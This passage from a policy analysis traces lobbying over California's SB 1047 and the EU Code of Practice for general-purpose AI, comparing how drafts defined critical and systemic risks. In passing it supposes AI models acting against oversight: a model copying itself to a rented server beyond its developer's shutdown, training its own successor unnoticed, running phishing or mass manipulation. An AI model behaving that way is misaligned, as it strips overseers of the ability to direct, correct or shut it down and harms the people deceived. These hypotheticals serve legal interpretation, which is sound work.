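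### OpenAI's argument for federal control

On the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom, OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon (OpenAI, 2024). The company supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but argued that CBRN risks were a matter of national security, better managed by federal bodies including the Department of Commerce, the National Security Council, and the defense and intelligence agencies. Kwon wrote that the country would be less well protected if states competed with these bodies for scarce experts. OpenAI did see a role for states on issues such as biased hiring and deepfakes, and in helping to build data centers.

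OpenAI did not propose a narrower definition of critical harm. It argued that national security matters should be left to the federal government, and the only critical harms it named were those from CBRN weapons. But attacks on critical infrastructure also involve national security, so the same reasoning would have removed them from state law. To accept it, the legislature would have had to give up most of the bill, not just narrow the definition. Anthropic had also argued that some decisions belonged to the federal government, but only decisions about the government's own use of force.

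OpenAI had a point about expertise, because the federal government holds much of the knowledge about making such weapons and keeps it secret. But SB 1047 required developers to write protocols, take reasonable care and consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute; it did not put California in charge of a weapons crisis. It also reserved seats on a state board for experts in CBRN weapons and in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. As OpenAI described them, the three bills it had endorsed in Congress would support the institute, give researchers access to AI resources and fund education, but none of these measures would require developers to test models for dangerous abilities.

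The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) made a similar case a day later, saying that the requirements were premature and duplicated federal work. It did not dispute the list of harms.

Wiener usually answered that Congress does not act. His opponents at the California Chamber of Commerce complained that he kept citing Congress's inaction on social media and data privacy. Anthropic agreed with Wiener on this point. Amodei wrote that these matters might in theory be best handled at the federal level, but he doubted that Congress would act in time, because serious misuse might be possible within one to three years.

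### Did the definition cover phishing?

On August 23, shortly before the Assembly vote, the coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce sent legislators a *Floor Alert* urging them to vote no. It claimed that the bill still defined critical harms so broadly that they included "automated phishing campaigns". On September 6, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other groups repeated the claim in a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill. Neither document explained which item in the definition covered phishing or mentioned the harm threshold.

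An ordinary phishing campaign would have been far outside the definition. A phishing campaign could most plausibly have met it under the item on the model's own conduct. For example, a model might email bank customers, collect their passwords and empty their accounts while the criminals who started it barely paid attention. The model would be acting with limited human oversight, people would lose property, and the scheme would be a crime if a human ran it. But the losses would also have to reach $500 million, which would require 250,000 victims at an average loss of $2,000.

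Phishing might also have qualified as part of a cyberattack on a power grid or water system, but that item had a harm threshold too.

The claim was therefore accurate about phishing on an enormous scale but misleading about the rest. It was more accurate in August than it would have been in June, when the item on the model's own conduct covered only serious or violent felonies.

The coalition could have made a better argument from the same wording. The cyberattack item covers "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", but the item on the model's own conduct leaves unclear whether losses from separate incidents count together. If a court added up the losses from thousands of unrelated, everyday phishing scams that different criminals had run with one model, the total might reach $500 million. The drafters could have prevented this by counting only losses from a single incident or from related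 ones, as the June text did for cyberattacks. The coalition did not ask for this change, and told Newsom that no amendment could have fixed the bill.

It also asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not eliminate all risk of a critical harm, although the bill prohibited release only where the risk was unreasonable.

### Were the harms theoretical or already illegal?

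Other opponents doubted that the listed harms justified a law. In August, NetChoice (2024), a trade association for online businesses, and seven other groups told Newsom that the harms were "entirely theoretical". One of the seven was Chamber of Progress, which had dismissed the bill's dangers as fiction in March. The groups wrote that nobody had misused a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to cause mass casualties. They also cited research concluding that models like ChatGPT cannot acquire new skills by themselves and therefore pose no existential threat.

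The statement about past misuse was correct at the time, and Anthropic had conceded that most existing models could not cause such harm. But the bill was meant for later models, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described in June as so advanced that none were yet known to exist. The record of weaker models is poor evidence about those. The research was irrelevant to most of the definition, because a person who gets help with a weapon or a cyberattack is using abilities the model already has, whether or not it can learn more without assistance.

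In its September letter, the California Chamber of Commerce coalition likewise wrote that the bill regulated technology that did not exist yet, for threats that did not appear imminent. The coalition also objected that cheaper models outside the bill could go on causing critical harms "unchecked", which is hard to reconcile with its first complaint.

Andreessen Horowitz argued instead that the listed harms were already illegal. Federal law bans large cyberattacks and the creation of bioweapons and other weapons of mass destruction, so the firm saw little benefit in another law aimed at AI. Those laws punish attackers, but they do not require developers to find out whether their models would help one. SB 1047 was meant to impose that duty, and the firm's real disagreement with Wiener was about whether developers should have it.

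### The veto

Axios reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it, as they wanted, but accepted only some of the industry's reasons.

Newsom agreed with the industry most clearly about model size. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. The California Chamber of Commerce coalition had made this argument since the spring and repeated it three weeks before the veto. Newsom also shared the industry's concern about innovation.

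He was right that the bill would have missed small models. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the bill's computing power threshold, but not its $100 million minimum training cost. A model trained from scratch for less than that would have stayed outside the bill, however dangerous it was.

Newsom also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, helps make critical decisions or uses sensitive data. These criteria concern how people use a system, while the bill's list of critical harms concerned what a model could help cause. The criteria might not cover the misuse that the bill was written to address. For example, a chatbot could explain to a hobbyist how to make a virus more contagious without operating in a high-risk environment, helping make critical decisions or using sensitive data.

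Newsom expressly rejected the suggestion by NetChoice and its allies that there was no problem to solve, and OpenAI's argument that California should stay out of AI's national security implications. He wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. But he made a concession to the skeptics by insisting that any such approach rest on empirical evidence.

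Newsom did not name any company in his veto message. Companies had pressed him for a veto, and eight members of California's congressional delegation had also written to him against the bill. He did not mention phishing or object to the list of critical harms, the $500 million threshold or the catch-all clause.

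## EU Code of Practice: comments on the first two drafts, November 2024 to March 2025

On September 30, 2024, the day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, about 1,000 people took part in the first plenary meeting on the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. California's legislators could put any danger into a bill, but the EU had already adopted the AI Act, which defines systemic risk, and the Code could only spell out what that definition covered. Companies could therefore argue that a category of risk went beyond the law, which they could not do in Sacramento.

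### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on top of a model.

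The definition has no harm threshold in deaths or euros. It also covers harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment, which SB 1047 left out. Laura Caroli writes in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, that the duties on systemic risk apply to models that reach 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 1047.

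Recital 110 of the Act, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties itself, gives examples of systemic risks. *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2024) describes the list as open-ended. It begins with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then names risks that international bodies had already identified, including CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control, models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation, and harm to privacy.

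Much of the later dispute was about the word "specific". Suppose a bank builds a loan-screening tool on a leading model, and the tool turns down qualified applicants from an ethnic minority. A crude scoring formula from the 1990s could have done the same. On a strict reading, the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, so the model's developer does not have to assess it as a systemic risk.

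But the strict reading would also exclude cyberattacks and chemical weapons, which the recital lists even though people broke into computer networks and made nerve agents long before language models existed. A capable model makes such attacks easier and increases their possible scale. It can also increase the scale of discrimination if thousands of banks, employers and landlords use products built on the same model. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a response by the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, makes this argument about fundamental rights in general. The strict reading has some support because the article is binding and the recital is not, but it is hard to argue that the EU's legislators meant to exclude a danger they had named as an example.

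### How the chairs drafted the Code

The Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs explain in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) that the Commission's AI Office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests. The 13 included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One working group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with systemic risk, and Matthias Samwald chaired the one on risk assessment.

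Caroli writes that the AI Office first leaned toward drafting behind closed doors, and opened the process after public and political pressure. At the September plenary, academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds of the participants, industry 21 percent and model providers 4 percent. ("Provider" is the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the market, usually its developer.) Providers also had their own group, where they could discuss the feasibility of the proposed measures directly with the AI Office. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, one workshop for providers took place on October 23, three weeks before the first draft came out. Caroli expected the most important exchanges to happen there, because providers would have to carry out the rules.

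Everyone else commented mainly through surveys. The form, preserved in COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), asked participants to rate each measure on a four-step scale and let them explain each rating in up to 2,000 characters. The lowest rating meant that the drafters should remove the measure entirely, and the highest meant that it was close to where it needed to be. Participants had two weeks to respond. The invitation, as reproduced in the response that the trade association ACT (2024) published, said that the final Code should reflect the submissions "as far as possible".

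The chairs received 354 responses and published the second draft on December 19, three weeks after the deadline for responses. They wrote that with so little time they had concentrated on clarifications and details, and that they might not yet have got to the passages that had not changed. The fact that the second draft did not adopt a request is therefore poor evidence that the drafters had rejected it.

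### The first and second lists

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), published on November 14, listed six systemic risks, and the second draft listed five.

| Category | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Offensive capabilities such as finding or exploiting vulnerabilities | Capabilities that could enable "large-scale sophisticated" attacks, including on critical systems |
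| CBRN weapons | "Dual-use science risks" that enable attacks | Risks of enabling attacks, for example by significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors; a note protects legitimate research |
| Loss of control | Inability to control powerful autonomous models | Renamed "loss of human oversight"; must potentially threaten public safety or lead to another systemic risk |
| Automated AI research | A category of its own | An example under loss of human oversight |
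| Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale persuasion, manipulation, disinformation or misinformation, with risks to democratic values and human rights | Large-scale *harmful* manipulation, specific to high-impact capabilities, with risks to fundamental rights or democratic values |
| Discrimination | Large-scale illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies | Large-scale illegal discrimination caused by a model's propensities; excludes intentional misuse and lawful expression |
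| Other risks | Signatories "may" identify more, such as major accidents, privacy violations and surveillance | Signatories "commit to considering" a longer list |

The first list probably came more from the Act than from lobbying. Its wording often follows Recital 110 closely, including the phrase "individuals, communities, or societies" for those who might suffer discrimination. The list's item on automated AI research has no exact counterpart in the recital, although the recital mentions models that train other models.

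Most of the December edits narrowed a category. The November draft did not clearly exclude honest large-scale persuasion, such as a charity using a model to write 50,000 truthful, personal appeals to voters. The December draft required harmful manipulation. On cyberattacks, the November draft would have covered a model that could find a flaw in a small shop's website, while the December draft required abilities that could enable a large, sophisticated attack.

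The second draft also narrowed the discrimination category by excluding intentional misuse. The category could cover a popular tenant-screening tool that had picked up a prejudice against foreign-sounding names from its training data, but not a landlord who deliberately told a model to reject applicants with such names. The draft attributed this risk to "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies as opposed to its abilities. That was a sensible description of bias, but it also made it easier to argue that discrimination did not come from high-impact capabilities and so was outside the Act.

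Merging automated AI research into the risk of losing human oversight made less difference. The second draft still gave automated research as an example of that risk, and added it to a separate list of capabilities that providers had to consider when analyzing risks.

The list of other risks became longer and more definite. In November the chairs had asked how the Code should treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. In December they put both on the list. They also added harm from models that control physical systems, and failures that spread because many services rely on a few models. The last item covered any other risk with large-scale negative effects on a range of interests, from economic stability to "non-human welfare". It resembled the catch-all clause in SB 1047, except that signatories only had to consider such risks when looking for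 further systemic risks.

The chairs also published the criteria behind their choices. Some came from Article 3(65). Others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it could happen faster than people could respond, set off further harms or be irreversible. Under a third set, major international frameworks should recognize the risk and a model provider should be able to assess it. The chairs accepted that providers might be able to assess some risks they could not reduce.

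The list's place in the Code was not settled. In a box above the list, the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" had to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that did not sign the Code, and that some of the criteria and lists might belong in its own guidelines instead.

The chairs explained the new criteria, but not why they had narrowed particular categories or who had asked them to. They may have been responding to comments from providers, but they could just as well have made some of the edits to stay close to the Act, since the item on manipulation now repeated the Act's phrase about high-impact capabilities. They may have dropped "persuasion" from the heading out of concern for free speech.

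Some of the pressure was for a broader list. In its comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) asked the chairs to delete "large-scale" and "illegal" from the discrimination category. It argued that "large-scale" might lead providers to neglect discrimination against small minorities, who most need the protection of the right to equal treatment. It also thought it was unclear how existing discrimination law applied to AI models. The second draft kept both words.

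### What the companies asked for

The best primary documents come from Germany, where Google's local subsidiary had to report its lobbying in the parliament's public Lobbyregister. Google Germany GmbH's entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) lists six papers that the company sent to ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025. The longest, at 102 pages, went to the economics ministry on January 15, the day comments on the second draft were due. National governments were worth lobbying because their representatives on the EU's AI Board would help assess the finished Code.

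The English-language *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, the only two-page paper on the list, went to the finance ministry on February 17. It complains of "scope creep" and says that the draft revived ideas that legislators had debated and rejected. Its one sentence on the risk categories asks that the taxonomy reflect risks "that can be effectively mitigated at the model level". Google wanted to avoid confusion about who in the value chain was responsible for what. The rest of the paper is about copyright, compulsory outside assessments, and how much providers would have to disclose about their models, training data and energy use.

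That sentence would have narrowed the list considerably. The chairs had asked whether a provider could assess a risk, while Google asked whether a provider could effectively reduce it. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with nerve agents, but it has much less control over whether a bank's loan tool that uses the bank's own data and instructions treats applicants fairly. Google's test therefore weakened the case for listing discrimination more than the case for listing weapons, although a developer can reduce some bias during training.

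*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that Google asked in a confidential paper for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the mandatory risks to the optional ones, and that Microsoft made the same request in identical words. This is the clearest known request from these months about a particular risk category, and the chairs made the change in the third draft.

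The investigators concluded from the identical wording that the two companies had coordinated. This is plausible, and there is other evidence that providers wrote together. Google also sent the German ministry for digital affairs and transport a joint paper, the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, on February 25. The paper, which is marked "confidential" but is in the public register, presents the views of several providers, with the caveat that it may not fully express the views of each. If Google and Microsoft copied their passage on discrimination from a shared text, their two papers are one request, which other companies may also have backed.

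Google and Microsoft had both joined the 2023 White House commitments, which also covered discrimination. Their position in 2025 did not strictly contradict those commitments, because a company can test for bias and still object to treating it as a systemic risk, with the assessment and documentation the Code required for such risks. But the contrast suggests that companies were more comfortable with a broad list of risks when it came with few obligations.

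The "additional risks" in the second draft, from December, were only partly "optional". A provider would have had to consider them but could then have decided that none was systemic for its model. Moving discrimination to that tier would still have been a demotion, because signatories had to treat every risk on the main list as systemic. The first draft already had a similar split, although the investigation describes the second draft as introducing it. The first draft's lower tier was weaker than the second draft's, since it said only that signatories "may" identify further risks.

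Meta's position on the risk categories is less clear. In a confidential paper in early 2025, it called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. The passages that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes do not name a risk that Meta wanted to remove, narrow or keep. Meta complained generally, both there and in public, that the requirements went beyond the AI Act. This could refer to the list of risks or, just as plausibly, to the rules on copyright and outside assessment. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, another paper in the German register, also asked the drafters to keep to the Act's scope and write less prescriptive measures.

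OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral were reportedly among the companies invited to the provider workshops. The investigation quotes no request from any of them about the list, but much of the feedback was private, so they may not have been content with it. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) recounts an early 2025 interview in which Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that Europe's key problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation. His remark was milder than what Google and Meta were writing, but it did not address which risks the Code should cover.

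The largest gap is the providers' comments on the first draft. The joint position paper thanks the chairs for considering concerns that providers had raised about that draft, and acknowledges some clarifications in the second. So providers objected in November and thought the chairs had taken some of their objections into account. But without those comments, nobody can check whether, for example, a provider proposed the words "large-scale sophisticated" before they appeared in the item on cyberattacks. According to the investigators' sources, other participants never received minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to share them.

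Copyright may have concerned the industry more than the risk list did. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, told the Swedish ministry in charge of AI policy that copyright was the "make or break" chapter. A nonprofit representative who followed the drafting told the investigators that companies had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but had resisted much more strongly on copyright.

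### The complaint about unequal access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl drew on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders to argue that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting and used them to weaken the Code. Their best evidence is the reported list of invitees to the provider workshops, which included fifteen US companies, nearly half of the total. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon were among them.

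The roughly 350 other organizations could not attend these workshops. In the working groups, their representatives typed questions into an online tool before meetings and voted on one another's questions. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, though some sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. During meetings, participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said organizers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

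In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. This was true by headcount, since providers made up 4 percent of the plenary. But a small workshop with the chairs gave participants more chance to explain a problem than a vote in a meeting of hundreds did.

The Commission denied the charge. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said nobody had received "structural favouring" and all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Euronews). The second claim is hard to accept, since the chairs themselves listed provider workshops as a feature of the process. The Commission could have defended the workshops more convincingly on practical grounds, because providers know which tests they can run and what those tests cost, and drafters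 need that information. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the French firm that led the consortium, had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. The Italian consultancy Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells services built on the large developers' models. The Brussels think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants organized meetings and reviewed or summarized written comments for the drafters. Summarizing matters most for the risk list, because a summary can make an objection look common or marginal.

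The investigation does not show that any summary was slanted. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be problematic from a democratic point of view. According to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, arguing that the Commission should have rejected the contractors under its own rules.

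Later that month, Paul Nemitz, a former director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati, who worked on EU policy at the nonprofit The Future Society, made a stronger claim. They wrote in an opinion piece that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. The piece cites no documents for this, and it concerns the last stage of drafting, well after companies had commented on the first two lists.

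Unequal access gave companies an opportunity to change the list, but other pressures favored the same changes. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Meta and Google had criticized the draft a week earlier, but by then the Commission had also made cutting regulation a general priority. US Vice President JD Vance warned at the same summit that European rules could kill the technology.

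The companies' strongest leverage was probably that signing was voluntary. A civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be a "massive waste of resources" if providers did not sign, so the drafters had to offer providers enough to get them to sign. Google eventually agreed and Meta refused (Kroet, 2025, *Google will sign up to EU’s AI Code despite concerns*).

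## EU Code of Practice: the third draft and the final text, March 2025 onward

The chairs received 336 responses to the second draft. On March 11, 2025, they published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), which took discrimination off the list of risks that every signatory had to assess, as Google and Microsoft had asked. Civil society groups and the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected within weeks.

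### The two appendices of the third draft

Appendix 1.1 listed four "selected" risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signatories had to assess all four for each of their models with systemic risk, and define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one they would consider unacceptable. The draft's example for cyber offence was a model that could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organization, for no more than human experts would cost. Tiers were optional for all other risks, a change the chairs attributed to stakeholder feedback.

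Appendix 1.2 listed "other types of risks for potential consideration":

- risks to public health, safety or public security, such as major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure
- risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent
- risks to society as a whole, such as harm to the environment, the financial system or democratic processes

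Critics called this second list optional, and they were nearly right. A provider had to assess a risk on the list if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk and the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. But the provider itself judged whether both conditions applied, and in their own note the chairs referred to risks that providers "may choose to assess". If a bank's loan-screening tool proved biased, the developer of the underlying model could conclude that the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities, because much older software discriminates too. It could then record that conclusion in its report to the AI Office and assess the risk no further.

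Automated AI research had its own category in the first draft, but the third draft still treated it as part of loss of control. The March wording covered research by a model that could lead to the "unpredictable emergence" of other powerful models without adequate safeguards. This would have included a model that trained its own successor unnoticed, but probably not one that sped up a laboratory's experiments under supervision. Automated research also stayed on a separate list of capabilities that could create systemic risk.

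### The dispute over fundamental rights

The chairs defended the shorter list in notes within the draft and in an online explainer. They argued that the Act's definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and said they had "sharpened" the list to fit it.

CDT replied on March 18 that the Act did not require such a tight link. A model must already pass a threshold before its provider has any duties on systemic risk, and CDT saw no reason to add another test for each risk. It pointed out that the Act describes systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents that infringe fundamental rights, and lets the Commission replace technical standards that neglect those rights.

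The Act's lead negotiators took CDT's side in a letter to Commissioner Virkkunen, made public on March 25. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) summarizes the letter's argument that a systemic risk can result simply from many people using a model. Caroli had helped write the Act as a European Parliament staffer.

The wording of Article 3(65) gives the negotiators' interpretation little support, though they presumably know what they meant. Under the definition, reach is one way for a risk to have a significant impact on the EU market, but the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. The chairs kept to their own reading, and in July they called this requirement the core component of the definition.

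CDT had a better argument, which works even on the chairs' reading. It cited research finding that larger models could show more prejudice against speakers of African American English, even though they were better at processing the dialect. If some forms of bias get worse as models improve, they may well be specific to the most capable models.

The chairs also wrote that the risks they had moved were serious, but that other rules dealt with them better. They named the AI Act's own rules on AI systems (the products that companies build on models), the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CDT went through these laws and found gaps in each:

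| Law | Gap according to CDT |
|---|---|
| AI Act rules on AI systems | Many products fall outside the high-risk categories. The maker of a high-risk product must manage only risks that it can reduce through the product's design or by giving users technical information. |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a model at all. |
| Digital Services Act | Its duty to assess risks applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. |
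| Digital Markets Act | It applies only to designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. |

The chairs' reliance on the Digital Markets Act looks particularly weak, since that law is about competition. On the AI Act, CDT rightly noted that if the bias comes from the model, the company that builds the product may be unable to remove it, and the developer may have no duty to try. A gap in other laws is a reason to want the Code to cover discrimination, but it does not make the risk systemic under Article 3(65), and the chairs could only include risks that met that definition.

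The explainer's arguments are known mainly from its critics, who describe them in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to Virkkunen whose signatories included the children's rights group 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19. According to the letter, defenders of the draft argued that risks to fundamental rights and to children arise more clearly in finished products, so the downstream companies that build those products are better placed to handle them. The signatories answered that the Act gives model providers a particular responsibility because so many products depend on their models, and that one company's duty does not cancel another's.

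CDT also objected on practical grounds that the draft required developers to document their measures for detecting bias in training data but did not require them to share this information with downstream companies. Those companies might therefore have to fix a problem they could not see.

The reply is strongest for child sexual abuse material. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues cite LAION-5B, a dataset in which outside researchers could find such material only because the dataset was open. Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders often can't check and clean it. The chairs had a better case for the loan-screening tool, since the bank controls much of how it works.

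The explainer also said the chairs wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on a type of safety framework that "many companies are already using". It cited frameworks from nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The joint letter's signatories replied that all but one of these frameworks failed to meaningfully address human rights and child abuse material, and that Google's and Meta's omitted bias and discrimination.

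Companies' frameworks are a sensible guide to how a developer can test a model, because the companies have tried the methods, but a poor guide to which risks the law covers, since each company chose its own categories and had no duty to follow the Act. The explainer also shows that companies could influence the Code without lobbying. The chairs would have used Google's published framework as one of their models even if Google had never written to a ministry.

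The Act also required the drafters to take international approaches into account, and the critics were largely right on this point. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues write that the Act's list of example risks comes almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for developers of advanced AI that covers bias and privacy. The *International AI Safety Report*, edited by Bengio, one of the EU Code's chairs, also covers both subjects. CDT overstated its case in saying that the draft left out environmental risks altogether, because Appendix 1.2 named them.

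The model-sharing platform Hugging Face criticized the list from the opposite direction to Google. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, it objected to the four selected risks themselves, as it had since the first draft. It wanted the Code updated regularly so that companies could focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead.

### The four risks in the final text

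The Act had set a deadline of May 2, 2025, for the finished Code, but the Commission published it on July 10. The chairs kept the same four risks in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), but renamed them "specified systemic risks" and rewrote the definitions.

| Risk | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
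| CBRN | Enabling attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors or increasing the potential impact | Nearly the same, but the increase in impact must be significant; adds the release and distribution of weapons, and covers related materials |
| Loss of control | Inability to oversee and control autonomous models, which may result in large-scale threats to safety or security, or in other systemic risks | Humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
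| Cyber offence | Offensive capabilities that could enable large-scale sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems | Enabling such attacks, including by significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the potential impact |
| Harmful manipulation | Targeted distortion of people's behavior that leads them to decisions they would not otherwise have made and is likely to cause significant harm on a large scale | Strategically distorting what people do or believe, through persuasion, deception or personalized messages aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions |

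The final text, published in July, defines loss of control more broadly than the March draft. If a model copied itself to a rented server, where its developer could not shut it down, and then did nothing harmful, the developer could have argued under the March wording that there was no large-scale threat. The July wording requires only that humans lose the ability to control the model. Automated AI research is also easier to include, because the final text lists "autonomously creating or improving AI models" as a possible cause of lost control, without mentioning unpredictable emergence.

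The July text broadened the definition of manipulation in two ways and narrowed it in another. It added beliefs to behavior, so the definition could cover a campaign that slowly persuades millions of people that an election was rigged, even if none of them acts on it. It also dropped the reference to significant harm. But it removed the March draft's express inclusion of large-scale fraud. A gang that used a model to run romance scams on 3,000 pensioners would meet the final definition only if 3,000 people counted as a large population.

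The chairs also dropped a test for manipulation risk that few developers could have passed for a general-purpose chatbot. As a guide, the March draft treated the risk as present unless a provider could rule out, beyond reasonable doubt, that a product built on its model would use the manipulative techniques that the AI Act bans.

In the items on weapons and cyberattacks, the word "significantly" works somewhat like a marginal risk test, because a model that adds little to what attackers can already do does not significantly lower the barriers. But under the glossary, what follows "including" is a minimum, so a smaller contribution could still fall within the definition. None of the four definitions sets a harm threshold in deaths or euros.

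The glossary also says that "model" generally covers versions with few or no safeguards. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a risk just because its public chatbot refuses dangerous requests. California's trade associations had attacked a similar clause in the first version of SB 1047, and legislators deleted it.

### The duty to look for other risks

A signatory must identify the four specified risks and, under Measure 2.1, list other risks that could stem from its model and be systemic. It starts from the five kinds of harm in the Act's definition and must draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material, public mental health and the concentration of power. It then analyzes the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

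This gave the critics part of what they wanted. The March draft required a provider to consider another risk only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose it, whereas the July text required every signatory to go through the process. The chairs also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the list of capabilities that can be a source of systemic risk.

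However, at the last step, a risk must still meet the Act's full definition of systemic risk, including the link to high-impact capabilities. Two developers could examine the same evidence of bias and disagree about whether it showed a systemic risk. Only the developer that found one would have to analyze it in depth and reduce it to an acceptable level.

The final Code still distinguishes between systemic risks. A signatory must treat the four specified risks as systemic whatever its own analysis shows, but it can conclude that discrimination is not systemic. Torchio and Goodger (2025) therefore overstate the change when they welcome the Code for no longer making such a distinction, in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre. They also want the AI Office to add discrimination to the appendix in a future revision, which would hardly matter if every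 risk already had the same status.

### Which company requests succeeded

Google and Microsoft asked the drafters to demote discrimination. The drafters did so in March and kept the change in July, despite protests from the Act's own negotiators. The evidence that the companies influenced this change is fairly good. Their request was specific, the change followed within weeks or months, and CDT had been asking for a broader category. But the chairs gave a legal reason that is at least arguable, and the safety frameworks they consulted pointed toward the same short list. The companies also did not get everything, since signatories still have to consider discrimination.

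Political pressure favored the companies. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that at a civil society workshop in late March, a participant, whom the meeting's rules prevented them from naming, said requirements on AI companies needed to be reduced so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The joint letter's signatories feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". Torchio and Goodger report that US officials also tried to influence the discussions.

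Google asked more broadly for a list limited to risks that developers can effectively mitigate at the model level. The chairs did not adopt this limit as a general rule, though it resembles the downstream argument. Such a rule would have made it hard to keep loss of control on the list, because nobody has shown that existing methods would reliably control a much more capable model. Under the third draft, providers would state, where appropriate, that mitigations for a risk did not exist yet, but would still have to assess that risk.

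The chairs' decision to keep manipulation is harder to explain. Like discrimination, manipulation does much of its harm through products and platforms that other companies run, and the AI Act already bans some manipulative techniques. The chairs therefore applied their argument about other laws inconsistently when they moved discrimination to the second list but not manipulation. They may have kept manipulation because a more capable model is probably more persuasive, which makes the risk easier to tie to high-impact capabilities.

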